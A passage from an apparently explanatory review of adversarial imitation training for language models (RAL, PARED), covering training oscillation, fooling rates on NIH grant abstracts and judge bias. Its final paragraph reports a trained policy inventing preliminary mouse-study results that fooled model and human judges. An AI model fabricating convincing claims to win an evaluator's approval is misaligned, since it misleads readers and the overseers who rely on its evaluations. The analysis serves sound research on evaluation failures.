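Training can oscillate without mode cycling. In RAL's largest experiment, the policy wrote abstracts for real titles of grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The discriminator's accuracy on current abstracts repeatedly fell and recovered, but its accuracy on abstracts from the replay buffer stayed high. The policy therefore probably couldn't regain its reward by returning to an earlier strategy, because the discriminator could still detect it. Bou's group interpret the swings as progress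 through increasingly subtle differences between generated and real abstracts. That is plausible, but they didn't measure whether the generated abstracts covered the full range of the real ones, and training was still unstable.

### What fooling a judge leaves open

Bou's group evaluated the grant abstracts by their *fooling rate*, which is how often an evaluator mistakes the real abstract for the generated one. A rate of 50% means the evaluator can't tell them apart. RAL fooled people who held or were studying for a biomedical PhD 55% of the time (±9 points). The policy before RAL training fooled them 44% of the time, and three leading language models fooled them 21–37% of the time. RAL fooled five language-model judges only 35% of the time, so they could still detect differences that the human evaluators missed.

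The high human score shows that the abstracts looked real, but the evaluators weren't asked whether the proposed research was good. The three leading models also hadn't been trained on NIH abstracts, so unfamiliarity with the style may partly explain their lower scores.

In PARED, answers also scored better while resembling the demonstrations less, at least by the measured features. Training with an updated reward, starting from the fine-tuned model, raised the win rate from 79.0% to 85.8%, but the distance between the feature distributions of the policy and the demonstrations roughly tripled, from 0.0075 to 0.0236. A single language model judged the answers, so some of the improvement may reflect its bias toward certain styles or lengths.

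A more serious problem is that training can reward false claims that sound true. One of RAL's grant abstracts, which fooled all five language-model judges and most of the human evaluators, described a new treatment for acute kidney injury. It claimed that preliminary studies in mice had shown the treatment to work better than a leading experimental drug. The policy had received only the proposal's title, so it invented these results. Real grant abstracts often include preliminary findings, which made the invented ones more convincing. Without real results, the discriminator cannot check whether an experiment took place. Bou's group suggest giving such results to both the policy and the discriminator.
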